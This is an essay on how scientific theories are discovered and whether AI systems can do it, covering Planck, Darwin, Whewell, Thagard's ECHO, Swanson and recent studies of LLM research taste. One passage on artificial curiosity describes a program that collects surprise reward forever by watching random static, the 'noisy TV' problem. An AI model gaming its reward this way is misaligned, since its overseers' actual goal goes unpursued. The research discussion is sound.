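Suppose a physicist must choose between extending a proven method to a new material and looking for a new theory of gravity. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, with a routine paper worth 1.

| Project | Chance of success | Payoff | Effort in years | Value |
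|---|---|---|---|---|
| New material | 80% | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Theory of gravity, cautious estimate | 2% | 1,000 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Theory of gravity, hopeful estimate | 5% | 1,000 | 8 | 6.25 |

The theory of gravity is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 3.2%. The physicist can look up how often projects like the new material have worked, but there is no such record for the theory, and nobody can measure whether its chance is 2% or 5%. The theory's payoff is just as uncertain. If it is 500 instead of 1,000, the new material is the better choice even at 5%. The decision therefore depends on estimates that the physicist has probably never written down and may only feel.

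Excellent judges of problems can get the chance of success and the payoff wrong. Einstein later said that Max Planck, as an older friend, had advised him not to work on gravity, because he would not succeed and nobody would believe him if he did. Planck thus put both close to zero. Yet he was open to new ideas, and had been one of the first leading physicists to support special relativity.

Choosing the right problem cannot fully explain who finds a theory. Huxley's contemporaries already regarded the origin of species as a great question, and Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein all worked on the electrodynamics of moving bodies. The choice of problem explains more about general relativity, where Einstein saw a difficulty worth years of work and Poincaré and Minkowski did not.

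### Planck's question in 1900

Planck's own greatest discovery shows the difference between fitting data and wanting to know why the fit works. He was studying black-body radiation, the radiation inside a hot, closed oven. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff had shown that its spectrum depends on the temperature and not on what the walls are made of. Planck later said this attracted him to the problem, because a result that held for every material seemed to point to something fundamental.

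By 1899 he believed he had derived the right formula for the spectrum, which Wilhelm Wien had proposed three years earlier. In October 1900 the experimenter Heinrich Rubens told him that at long wavelengths the energy rises in proportion to the temperature, which contradicts Wien's formula. Planck found a replacement almost at once. He had been studying the entropy S of a tiny electrical oscillator in the oven wall as a function of its energy U. Wien's formula implies that the second derivative of S is proportional to −1/U, while Rubens's result implies −1/U². Planck wrote down a simple expression that behaves like the first when U is small and like the second when U is large. In modern notation it is

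d²S/dU² = −k/[U(U + hν)],

where ν is the oscillator's frequency and k and h are constants. The slope of S is one over the temperature T, so integrating gives

U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1).

Planck presented the formula on 19 October, and by the next morning Rubens had found that it fitted his measurements. A program rewarded only for accuracy would have stopped there, because it had no error left to reduce.

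Planck did not stop. In his Nobel lecture, twenty years later, he said that even a perfectly accurate formula would have been worth little more than a lucky guess, and that he had started looking for its physical meaning on the day he found it. He was prepared to give up almost any belief about physics except the laws of thermodynamics. In the end he used a statistical method of Ludwig Boltzmann's that he had long resisted, in which the entropy depends on the number of ways the oscillators can share their energy. To count the ways, Planck divided the energy into equal units. Two oscillators can share three units in four ways, for example: 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3. In general, N oscillators can share P units in

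(N + P − 1)! / [P! (N − 1)!]

ways. This leads to the October formula if each unit has the energy hν. In calculations like this, Boltzmann normally let the units shrink to nothing at the end, but if Planck had done so, he would have lost the formula.

The derivation, which he presented on 14 December, also gave the constants a physical meaning. It connected k to the number of atoms in a given amount of gas, so Planck could use measurements of radiation to calculate the charge of the electron, which no one could have done from the fit alone. His figure was about 2% below the modern one and more accurate than the direct measurements of the time.

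Planck's case is only partly an example of taste in choosing problems. He had been trying to derive the spectrum for years, so to some extent he was continuing earlier work. He also didn't fully understand what he had found. Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck did not yet believe in 1900 that an oscillator's energy really comes in units, and that this idea came from Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest a few years later. But several physicists proposed radiation formulas in 1900, and Planck was the one who thought a successful formula still needed explaining.

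### Three categories of discovery

Shalyt and colleagues count Planck's October formula as an equation that fits the data without a principle behind it. The table gives more of their examples for the three categories described earlier, which they label A, B and C.

| Category | Kind of discovery | Found by people | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New solution or capability | Transistors | Predictions of weather and protein folding |
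| B | New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C | New principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None |

An AI system could produce a major theory and still leave the box empty. The Standard Model is in category B, although most physicists would call it a major theory, and natural selection would be hard to place in category C because Darwin stated it without mathematics. Outside physics, category C includes one recent framework, a mathematical structure that unifies formulas for constants such as π, which people found with the help of algorithms.

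They offer three reasons for the gap. The first is the ability to judge how much a question would yield for the effort. Some leading physicists have a "gut feeling" for questions that are both deep and manageable, but they rarely write it down, so AI models have little of it to learn from. The second is persistence, or "obsession". Einstein worked on relativity for a decade, and Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller went against expectations for years before discovering a new family of superconductors. Third, they argue that developers train LLMs towards consensus. Predicting the next word favours what people usually write, and training on human ratings favours answers that seem sensible to raters, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

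Persistence seems the easiest of these to supply, since software can keep a machine working on one goal indefinitely, but the goal has to be worth pursuing. Einstein also spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, without success. The argument about consensus is weaker for training in which a computer checks the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because an unpopular answer earns full marks if it is right. No such check exists for the value of a question. Disagreeing with the consensus is easy to automate but seldom useful, because most ideas that look wrong to experts are wrong.

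Shalyt and colleagues suggest building a "theory-building sandbox", in which an AI system proposes a principle, uses algebra software to work out what follows, and revises the principle when it runs into a contradiction. Contradictions would provide the error signal that data do not. This should help the system estimate whether an idea can succeed, but it would help less with estimating the payoff, since a consistent theory may still be unimportant.

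### Wolf's answer to Amodei

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made a similar complaint in March 2025, in response to an October 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guessed that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In January 2026 he wrote that such systems might be only one or two years away, as Fortune (2026) reported.

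Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, predicted "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher, because he could answer other people's questions but found it hard to challenge what he had learned. He thought AI developers were making the same kind of student. Their hardest tests have definite answers that somebody already knows, but a scientific revolution needs someone to ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?" In 2016 a DeepMind program astonished experts at the board game Go with its 37th move in one game, but Wolf saw the move as a brilliant answer to a set question. He thought the equivalent of Einstein's work would be to invent a game as good as Go.

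Amodei's forecast was about biology and medicine, but Wolf described it as covering all the scientific discoveries of the century. Amodei had also allowed for slow experiments, missing data and the complexity of living things. He relied more on discoveries such as new measuring techniques than on new theories, so his forecast could come true without any machine becoming an Einstein.

Both men used the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence. Wolf argued that models do not make leaps like seeing that part of a bacterial immune system could edit genes. Amodei argued that CRISPR took 25 years and would have come sooner with more intelligence. The history supports neither argument very well. Most of the delay came before anyone knew what the system did. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody demonstrated that they belong to an immune system until 2007. Jennifer Doudna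 and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to use the system as a programmable cutting tool in 2012.

Wolf wrote in his essay that LLMs had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That stopped being true by May 2026 at the latest, with the Erdős result. But he also expected AI to find elegant proofs soon, and said that these would not count as revolutions. His main claim, that models answer questions better than they ask them, is about problem selection and is still open.

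### What artificial curiosity supplies

One might hope to solve the problem by making machines curious. The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards a program for being surprised:

reward = (prediction − observation)².

The program therefore seeks out situations it cannot yet predict. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave a similar reward to a program playing the video game Super Mario Bros. Standing still soon became predictable, so the program learned to get through about 30% of the first level without receiving any points from the game.

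A program can collect this reward forever by watching a television that shows random static, because static is never predictable. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" problem in 2018 with a program exploring a virtual maze. When they added a television to the maze and let the program change channels, the program learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

Schmidhuber had suggested a better reward in 1991. A program should earn it for *learning progress*, the amount by which its predictions improve:

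reward = error before learning − error after learning.

Suppose that a program spends an hour watching each of three things. The errors here are invented for illustration.

| What it watches | Error before | Error after | Reward for surprise at the end | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock it already understands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A swinging pendulum | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

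Rewarding progress instead of surprise shifts the preference from the static to the pendulum. Schmidhuber later generalised the idea to *compression progress*, the number of bits by which a new theory shortens the program's description of everything it has observed. In the earlier example of the six planets, finding Kepler's law shortened the message from 18 characters to 5, so it would earn a reward of 13.

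Compression progress would also have given Planck a reason to continue after October. His derivation didn't shorten the radiation formula, but it meant the electron's charge could be calculated instead of measured separately. A program would detect this gain only if its observations included electrons as well as radiation from ovens, and somebody has to decide which observations to include.

A program could earn even this reward without having taste in problems. It could do so steadily by learning the bus timetables of one town after another, since each has regular patterns that are new to it. Huxley's contemporaries also learned something from every new fossil. The reward comes sooner for easy subjects, and Einstein's work on gravity would have earned little for long periods between 1907 and 1915. AM, which also scored its own tasks, had a similar difficulty.

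Another difficulty is that a program can measure how much it has learned only afterwards, so Schmidhuber's designs have it predict from experience which activities will bring progress. This is a simple form of taste, but it is most reliable for problems like those the program has already encountered. To do better, the program needs some standard of which discoveries matter, and researchers have looked for one in scientists' judgements.

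### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, reviewed methods of getting research ideas from LLMs. They found that most methods stay at what Boden called the combinational or exploratory level, and that the field has no standard measure of how good an idea is. Most studies ask experts or other models to rate the ideas.

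Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such ratings by having researchers carry out the ideas. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated an LLM's ideas about language processing as more novel than those of human researchers. For the new study, 43 recruited researchers were each randomly assigned one idea within their preferred topics. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote short papers about them. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the projects from 1 to 10.

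| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The LLM ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. The difference in how far the scores fell is statistically significant, which suggests that the experts initially rated the LLM ideas too highly. The experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because their final lead isn't statistically significant if each idea counts once. Across all the ideas, scores from before the work generally predicted later scores poorly, so the experts couldn't reliably tell which ideas would turn out well either. The experiment used Claude 3.5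 Sonnet, an old model, and the result may not apply to models of late 2026.

### Training models to judge

Since then, several groups have tried to train or test models as judges. Some of their work corresponds to separate terms in the formula for choosing a project.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested whether language models can predict which research ideas will succeed. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods that researchers had tried on the same benchmark, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked models which method had scored higher. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% after training on other pairs from the collection, and 71.35% when it was also trained to give reasons. Evidently, past results contain patterns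 that help predict which methods will work, and a small model can learn them. But the question and the scoring method were already fixed for each pair.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's payoff as a paper's expected citations over time. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was reversed. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. They then used a smaller version of this model to provide the reward for training another model to propose ideas. Three LLMs rated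 its ideas above those of the untrained model about 80% of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out, which is a serious omission given Si and colleagues' results.

Models do less well when judged against the opinions of experienced researchers. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. *TASTE* uses 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and estimates that experienced researchers agree with the resulting preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, matched those preferences 60% of the time, when guessing would match about 50%.

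Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether LLMs can recognise a flawed method before anyone spends time on it. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 1,099 real proposals. A later study of research taste cites their work as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. Models may also look for the wrong things. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do.

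### Whether models miss the question or the approach

The largest of these studies, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), disagrees with the view that choosing the problem is the hard part. It gave six models the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers researchers published in those areas in 2026. Because human papers resemble one another only loosely, the study used the overlap among them as a baseline. The proposals' overlap with the human papers was about 26% of that baseline in the literature cited and 18% in ideas.

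Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models find the right directions but not the right ways to pursue them. In one area, they labelled each proposal and paper with its task and method. When one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was assigned topics and could see earlier proposals, its proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, but very few of its specific approaches matched theirs.

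The results for specific problems weaken this conclusion. Within the same area, about 19% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper, but only about 3% shared one with a proposal from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even when the model was assigned a topic. For approaches, the figures were 4.5% and 0.4%. The model did worst on approaches, but it was also far behind on problems when they were described more specifically than by a label. In every test, people had already chosen the research area. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026.

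Eleven reviewers also compared 96 proposals with 96 of the human papers. They were not told which was which, but they correctly guessed that most of the proposals came from AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the expected success of the human papers at 71 and the proposals at 50. The gap was larger for proposals that resembled no human paper, so most of the unusual ideas seemed weak and not opportunities that people had overlooked.

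### Whether citations and ratings measure taste

All of these studies measure taste by what other researchers cite, publish or prefer. Citations show what people went on to use, but Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, object that they depend more on the visibility of the researchers and the prestige of the journal than on quality. Those factors cannot fully explain the results, since Tong and colleagues found that training still helped when they matched pairs by researcher and institution. But Tong and colleagues acknowledge that influential work sometimes attracts few citations at first. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity, published in 1866, had little influence until 1900. Results on predicting citations are also mixed. *TastyBench*, an early research update, found leading models bad at predicting how quickly papers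 gather citations, though it also suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of taste.

Trehan and Chopra instead used the preferences of a paper's own authors. They showed eight LLMs the goals and results of 19 recent papers and asked which of two next steps to take, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45.0–67.5% of 80 comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. Always picking the option more similar to the paper's text would have scored 80%, better than any of the models. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair once chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model could therefore score well on this test without any judgement, or might score poorly only because both options were reasonable.

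Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with using resemblance to later papers as a measure. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model they tested, matched more human ideas than any other model but received the worst ratings from reviewers. Ratings also have a weakness. Si and colleagues found that they change a great deal once someone has carried out the idea.

These measures capture how well a model predicts what a research community will value. Models can clearly learn some of this skill, which is useful for choosing the next project within an established field. But it is a poor guide to the rare project that the community undervalues, where taste matters most for a major theory. An expert panel in 1913 that included Planck would probably have given Einstein's work on gravity a low score. A better test would be to train a model to judge research using only papers and citations from before a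 great discovery, then see how it ranks the early, unfinished versions of the idea against the respectable projects of the same year.

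## The view that a theory is made by fitting evidence together

On another account, Darwin's contemporaries failed to see that facts about fossils, islands, embryos and farm animals, many of them already published, had the same explanation. Whewell gave the best-known description of the skill they lacked.

### Consilience

Whewell thought that facts form a law only when someone supplies an idea that connects them. He called this step *colligation*. His main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, was the orbit of Mars. Tycho Brahe had observations of the planet's positions, but Kepler realised that they lie on an ellipse, partly because he had a very clear idea of an ellipse. Kepler then extended the result to the unobserved points of the orbit, and then to the other planets. Whewell accepted that scientists may try several guesses first, but he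 thought they choose among them by inference, not luck.

A theory then has to pass three tests. It should predict facts not yet observed, and it should become more unified as it grows, without needing a new assumption for every new fact. It should also show *consilience*, which is the support a theory gains when it explains kinds of facts it was not devised to explain. Newton worked out his theory of gravity from the motions of the planets and the Moon, and it also explained the tides and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. People can adjust a false theory until it fits the facts they already have, but it would be a strange coincidence if it then fitted other kinds of facts.

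Consilience can also change the laws and concepts it connects. The philosopher Menachem Fisch, in *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (1985), distinguished cases in which an older law changes its meaning from cases in which the new theory has to stretch its own concepts. Kepler's third law is an example of the first kind. Kepler thought that D³/P² was the same for every planet, but in Newton's theory it depends on the combined mass of the planet and the Sun, so Jupiter's value is about a thousandth larger than the Earth's.

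### Inference to the best explanation

Philosophers use the word "abduction" in two senses. Peirce used it mostly for how people come up with hypotheses. Most philosophers now use it for a way of deciding which hypothesis to believe, also called *inference to the best explanation*. The textbook rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), is to infer that whichever of the candidate explanations best explains the evidence is true. "Best" usually means some balance of simplicity, generality and agreement with well-established theories, and philosophers have found these qualities hard to define.

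In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later used the same reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, Vulcan, but the true explanation was general relativity, which nobody had thought of in 1859. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected more generally that choosing the best available explanation may lead people to believe "the best of a bad lot", unless they have some special talent for including the right answer among the few they think of.

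Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, replies that such cases refute only badly formulated versions of the rule. That may be right about when people should believe an explanation. But the rule helps someone discover a theory only once the right explanation is on the list, and the rule doesn't supply that explanation.

### Darwin's notebooks

Darwin sailed round the world on the survey ship *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836. In South America he dug up fossils of huge armoured animals that resembled the armadillos still living there, and on the Galápagos Islands he collected mockingbirds that differed from one island to another. He did not label most of his finches by island, which counts against the popular accounts that often have him discovering evolution on the Galápagos. In early 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told him that the mockingbirds belonged to three separate species, and that several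 birds Darwin had taken for different kinds were closely related finches.

Darwin began his first notebook on how species change in July 1837. The psychologist Howard Gruber studied Darwin's notebooks for *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found a succession of theories. In the first, simple living particles called monads keep arising from lifeless matter and developing into higher forms. Each monad has a fixed lifespan, so all the species descended from it die out together, which would explain extinction. Darwin soon dropped this theory and gave more weight to the idea that animals' habits change their bodies and that their offspring inherit the changes. He never entirely gave up that idea.

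On 28 September 1838 he was reading Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Malthus argued that a human population with nothing to hold it back doubles every 25 years, and that the food supply cannot keep up. Any species that doubled in every generation would multiply about a million times in 20 generations. That plainly doesn't happen, so most of the young must die or fail to breed. *Inferring and Explaining*, a textbook, follows the biologist Ernst Mayr in setting out Darwin's reasoning as three inferences from five facts. In outline, they are:

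1. Every species could multiply enormously, yet populations stay roughly stable and resources are limited. Individuals must therefore struggle to survive.
2. Individuals differ from one another, and their offspring inherit many of the differences. Individuals with useful differences will therefore tend to leave more offspring, which is natural selection.
3. Over many generations, natural selection will change a species and can produce new ones.

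The argument looks almost like a deduction when it is set out like this, which may be why Huxley felt so stupid for having missed it. But the facts came from different subjects. Gruber also found little sign in Darwin's notebooks of a sudden conversion. Darwin had come close to the idea before the entry on Malthus, and soon after it he was writing about other things.

In his autobiography, Darwin said he first understood how breeders produce new varieties by choosing which animals to mate, and that Malthus then showed him how something similar could happen in nature. His notebooks cast doubt on this order. He had read breeders' pamphlets by the spring of 1838, but he spelled out the comparison only towards the end of the year, after he had read Malthus. Historians still disagree about how much the breeders contributed to the discovery itself.

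Darwin spent much of the next twenty years finding out what else the theory could explain. He wrote a short sketch in 1842 and a long essay in 1844, and worked on barnacles for eight years. To test whether plants could reach distant islands by sea, he soaked 87 kinds of seed in salt water for 28 days, and 64 still germinated. He measured puppies and newly hatched pigeons of different breeds and found that they differed much less than the adults did. Embryos of different species also resemble one another more than the adults do. He noted that remote islands often have bats but no native frogs, although frogs do well there when people bring them. Bats can fly across the sea, while salt water kills frogs and their eggs. The pattern therefore makes sense if the animals had to travel to the islands, but is odd if a creator put each species where it could live.

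In a letter to Lyell, Darwin described his method as inventing a theory and seeing "how many classes of facts the theory would explain" (quoted in Mangan and Palmer, 1989, *New science for old*). This is very nearly Whewell's test, but Darwin's evidence only partly passes it. Fossils and island species had led him to evolution, so it was no surprise that evolution explained them. Embryos are a better example of evidence that passes. Most of this evidence also supports common descent, the idea that species share ancestors, much more than it supports natural selection as the cause of the changes. Within about twenty years of the *Origin of Species*, most biologists had accepted common descent, but they went on arguing about natural selection until the 1930s.

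### Wallace's route

Wallace left school at about 14 and earned his living collecting and selling animals from the tropics. He had hoped to explain the origin of species since 1845, when he read *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous bestseller about evolution. In 1855, while in Borneo, he published a paper arguing that each new species appears close, in both place and time, to a similar existing species. In February 1858 he was ill with fever in the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia, when he remembered Malthus's essay, which he had read more than twelve years earlier. By his own account, he worked out natural selection within a few hours. He then sent Darwin an essay about it.

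The two men shared several things besides knowledge and drive. Both already believed that species change, so they were looking for a cause. Lyell knew the evidence about as well as anyone but resisted the idea that species change. Both men had also collected many specimens of the same species in different places, and so had seen how much individuals vary and how one species gives way to a similar one across a river or a strait. And both had read Malthus. With only two discoverers to compare, we can't tell which of these things mattered. Reading Malthus was certainly not enough, because thousands of people had read his famous essay.

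The breeders' evidence seems not to have been necessary either. Wallace did not use the comparison with breeding, and his essay argues that domestic animals are a poor guide to what happens in the wild. He also did not need twenty years of work on embryos and seeds. This suggests that putting a few facts together was enough to find natural selection, and that the much larger task of fitting in everything else was needed mainly to show that it was right. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had published the principle in 1831 in an appendix to a book about timber for ships, but he did little to connect it with other evidence, and hardly anyone noticed it.

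### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

Whewell and Darwin both judged a theory by how well it holds many facts together, but neither gave a way to calculate this. In 1989 Thagard proposed one, along with a program called ECHO that carries it out. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, lists seven principles, which come to roughly this:

- A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and with any other hypotheses that help it do so. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these connections are.
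- Two hypotheses support each other if they explain similar things in similar ways.
- Reports of observations are acceptable to some degree on their own, though a program may still reject them.
- Hypotheses that contradict each other, or compete to explain the same fact, count against each other.
- Whether to accept a statement depends on how well it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis loses credit if it leaves much of the relevant evidence unexplained.

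ECHO represents each hypothesis and each piece of evidence as a *unit*, which has an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Units that cohere have a link with a positive weight, and units that conflict have one with a negative weight. One special unit always has an activation of 1 and is linked to all the evidence. Every other unit usually starts at 0, and the program updates them all together, again and again, until they stop changing. For each unit j, it first adds up the activations of the units linked to it, each multiplied by the weight w of the link:

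netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ.

It then calculates the new activation from the old one, aⱼ:

new aⱼ = aⱼ(1 − d) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ) if netⱼ is positive, and

new aⱼ = aⱼ(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ + 1) otherwise.

Here d is a decay rate, which pulls each unit back towards 0. Thagard's usual settings are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative ones and 0.05 for decay.

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) describes a small network in which two hypotheses compete and one explains more than the other. Suppose the first hypothesis is that species share ancestors and the second is that God created each species separately. Both explain why animals have complex organs that suit their way of life, but only common descent explains why remote islands have bats and no frogs. With Thagard's settings, the activations are as follows.

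| Unit | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | In the end | In the end, if creation also explains the islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex organs | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Bats but no frogs | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Common descent | 0 | 0.003 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Separate creation | 0 | 0.002 | −0.17 | 0.34 |

In the first cycle, only the evidence gains activation. In the second, common descent receives support from two facts and separate creation from one. The activation of separate creation keeps rising for a while, but the negative link between the hypotheses eventually pushes it below zero, and the program rejects that hypothesis.

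The last column shows the effect of adding a single link. A creationist could say that God chose to put bats but not frogs on remote islands. If the programmer counts that as an explanation, the two hypotheses tie.

ECHO does not always find the most coherent answer. A network of 100 statements has about 10³⁰ combinations of acceptance and rejection, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can find the best one in every case. They report that ECHO still worked well in more than a dozen historical and legal cases and always settled in fewer than 200 cycles. A simpler method accepts or rejects the statements one at a time and never revises a decision. In the small network it would accept separate creation if that came first, and Thagard and Verbeurgt suspect that people with limited memory and attention sometimes reason this way.

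Using probabilities instead would require far more information. Thagard's largest network, on Copernicus's case against Ptolemy, had 143 statements. He calculated that a standard probabilistic version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities. Only 469 of these could come directly from ECHO's links, and no historian could supply the rest.

### What ECHO left to the programmer

To simulate Darwin's argument, Thagard took about fifteen pieces of evidence from the *Origin of Species*, including extinction, the distribution of related species, similar embryos and useless organs. He entered them into the program ECHO, along with Darwin's hypotheses, the analogy with breeding and the rival hypothesis of separate creation. He linked the creation hypothesis to only a few of the facts. ECHO accepted Darwin's hypotheses and rejected creation.

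This shows that Darwin's argument, as Thagard understood it, favours Darwin. But Thagard supplied both the hypotheses and the links, much as BACON's programmers supplied its variables. He took the links from Darwin's own book, which was bound to present creation as a poor explanation. The program only weighed the hypotheses it was given. It could not have proposed natural selection or noticed that natural selection bears on embryos, as Darwin did.

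Mangan and Palmer raise a different objection. Darwin's opponents disagreed with him partly about what counts as a good explanation, including how much an analogy with farm animals can prove. ECHO applies the same principles to both sides, and no result can change them. Mangan and Palmer conclude that ECHO models what Kuhn called normal science, not revolutions. They sketched a network that would also represent the principles as units, so that the program could learn which kinds of explanation tend to succeed, but they had not worked out all the details.

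### Swanson and the undiscovered connection

Researchers have also written programs to search for facts that belong together, a step ECHO leaves out. The approach goes back to Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold because small blood vessels close up. Medical journals had published about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's disease and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil, but researchers on the two subjects had almost no contact. Articles on Raynaud's disease reported that patients had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped together and blood vessels that reacted too strongly, all of which fish oil reduced, according to articles on fish oil.

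Swanson's method became known as the ABC model. If one set of articles shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and no article mentions A and C together, then "A affects C" may be an unnoticed discovery. In a later letter to an information science journal, Swanson pointed to a controlled trial in 32 patients that researchers at Albany Medical College reported in 1988. The researchers concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate the cold and delay the spasms. In the full results, published a year later, the benefit appeared only in patients whose condition was not caused by another disease.

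The hard part is choosing among the connections. A library with 10,000 topics has about 50 million pairs of topics, and common topics such as blood pressure link a huge number of them. Most of these links are useless or already obvious to doctors. Swanson had to read the articles and judge which links made medical sense, and his later software made lists for people to go through.

### Language models that propose hypotheses

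LLMs can do some of this judging, because they can read what an article claims instead of only matching its keywords. In February 2025 Google announced an "AI co-scientist", in which several copies of its Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. When researchers asked it for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, it suggested, among others, an experimental compound called KIRA6. Low doses inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. This is an early result, because many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

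José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the same system how a certain kind of DNA gets into many species of bacteria. His team had found the answer by experiment but had not yet published it. The DNA makes its own virus-like shells and attaches them to tails made by many different viruses. Within two days, the system ranked this explanation first. It had access to an earlier paper from the team describing how the DNA takes tails from viruses, and Penadés later said that the pieces had all been published separately. For some time his team had assumed that the tails had to come from a virus in the same cell, and the system may simply not have relied on that assumption.

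In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described a system called Robin, which combines LLMs that search the literature with one that analyses data. To treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin suggested helping the cells that support the retina clear away waste. It then proposed drugs to test, and people ran the experiments. After analysing the first results, Robin suggested further drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the cells' ability to take up waste. Researchers had previously proposed related drugs for the other main form of the disease, so the idea was less remote than Swanson's.

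Some systems combine subjects that are further apart. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of LLM agents that propose an idea, check whether it is new, run the analysis and write a paper. One of Denario's papers applies methods from quantum physics and machine learning to data on how cosmic structures merged, to estimate basic properties of the universe. Denario's developers, who asked experts to assess the papers, see it as an assistant that explores many possibilities superficially so that people can study the most promising ones in depth.

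### From a connection to a theory

These systems join findings across subjects, and so did Darwin when he applied Malthus's argument about people to every living thing. His step was similar in logical form to Swanson's, but much more followed from it. Fish oil and thick blood explain something about one disease, in terms that doctors already used. Natural selection was a new principle, and Darwin could apply it to questions about instincts, islands and flowers that had nothing to do with Malthus.

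A system that looks for pairs of topics is unlikely to find such a principle by searching for larger groups. There are about 800 million billion ways to choose five topics from 10,000, so it could not check them all, and it would have no obvious way to recognise the right five. Darwin used a candidate explanation to decide where to look for evidence, rather than trying combinations. It led him to consult pigeon breeders and soak seeds in salt water.

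A machine could try to work the same way. It would start with a proposed cause, infer what else should be true if the cause is real, and check this in subjects that played no part in the proposal. Developers could even score hypotheses for consilience. For example, they could let a system build its hypothesis from fossils and farm animals, withhold everything about islands and embryos, and then measure how much of the withheld evidence the hypothesis explains better than its rivals do. The system would also have to abandon hypotheses that fail, as Darwin abandoned his monads.

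An LLM could probably draw the links that Thagard drew by hand. But LLMs can write a plausible explanation of almost anything, including why a creator would leave frogs off an island, and the worked example showed that one link based on such an explanation can turn a clear verdict into a tie. ECHO's penalty for extra hypotheses would help only if the model listed all the assumptions its explanation needed. A stricter rule would count an explanation only if the hypothesis would have led the system to predict the fact before seeing it. Under that rule, common descent would count as explaining the missing frogs, but separate creation would not.

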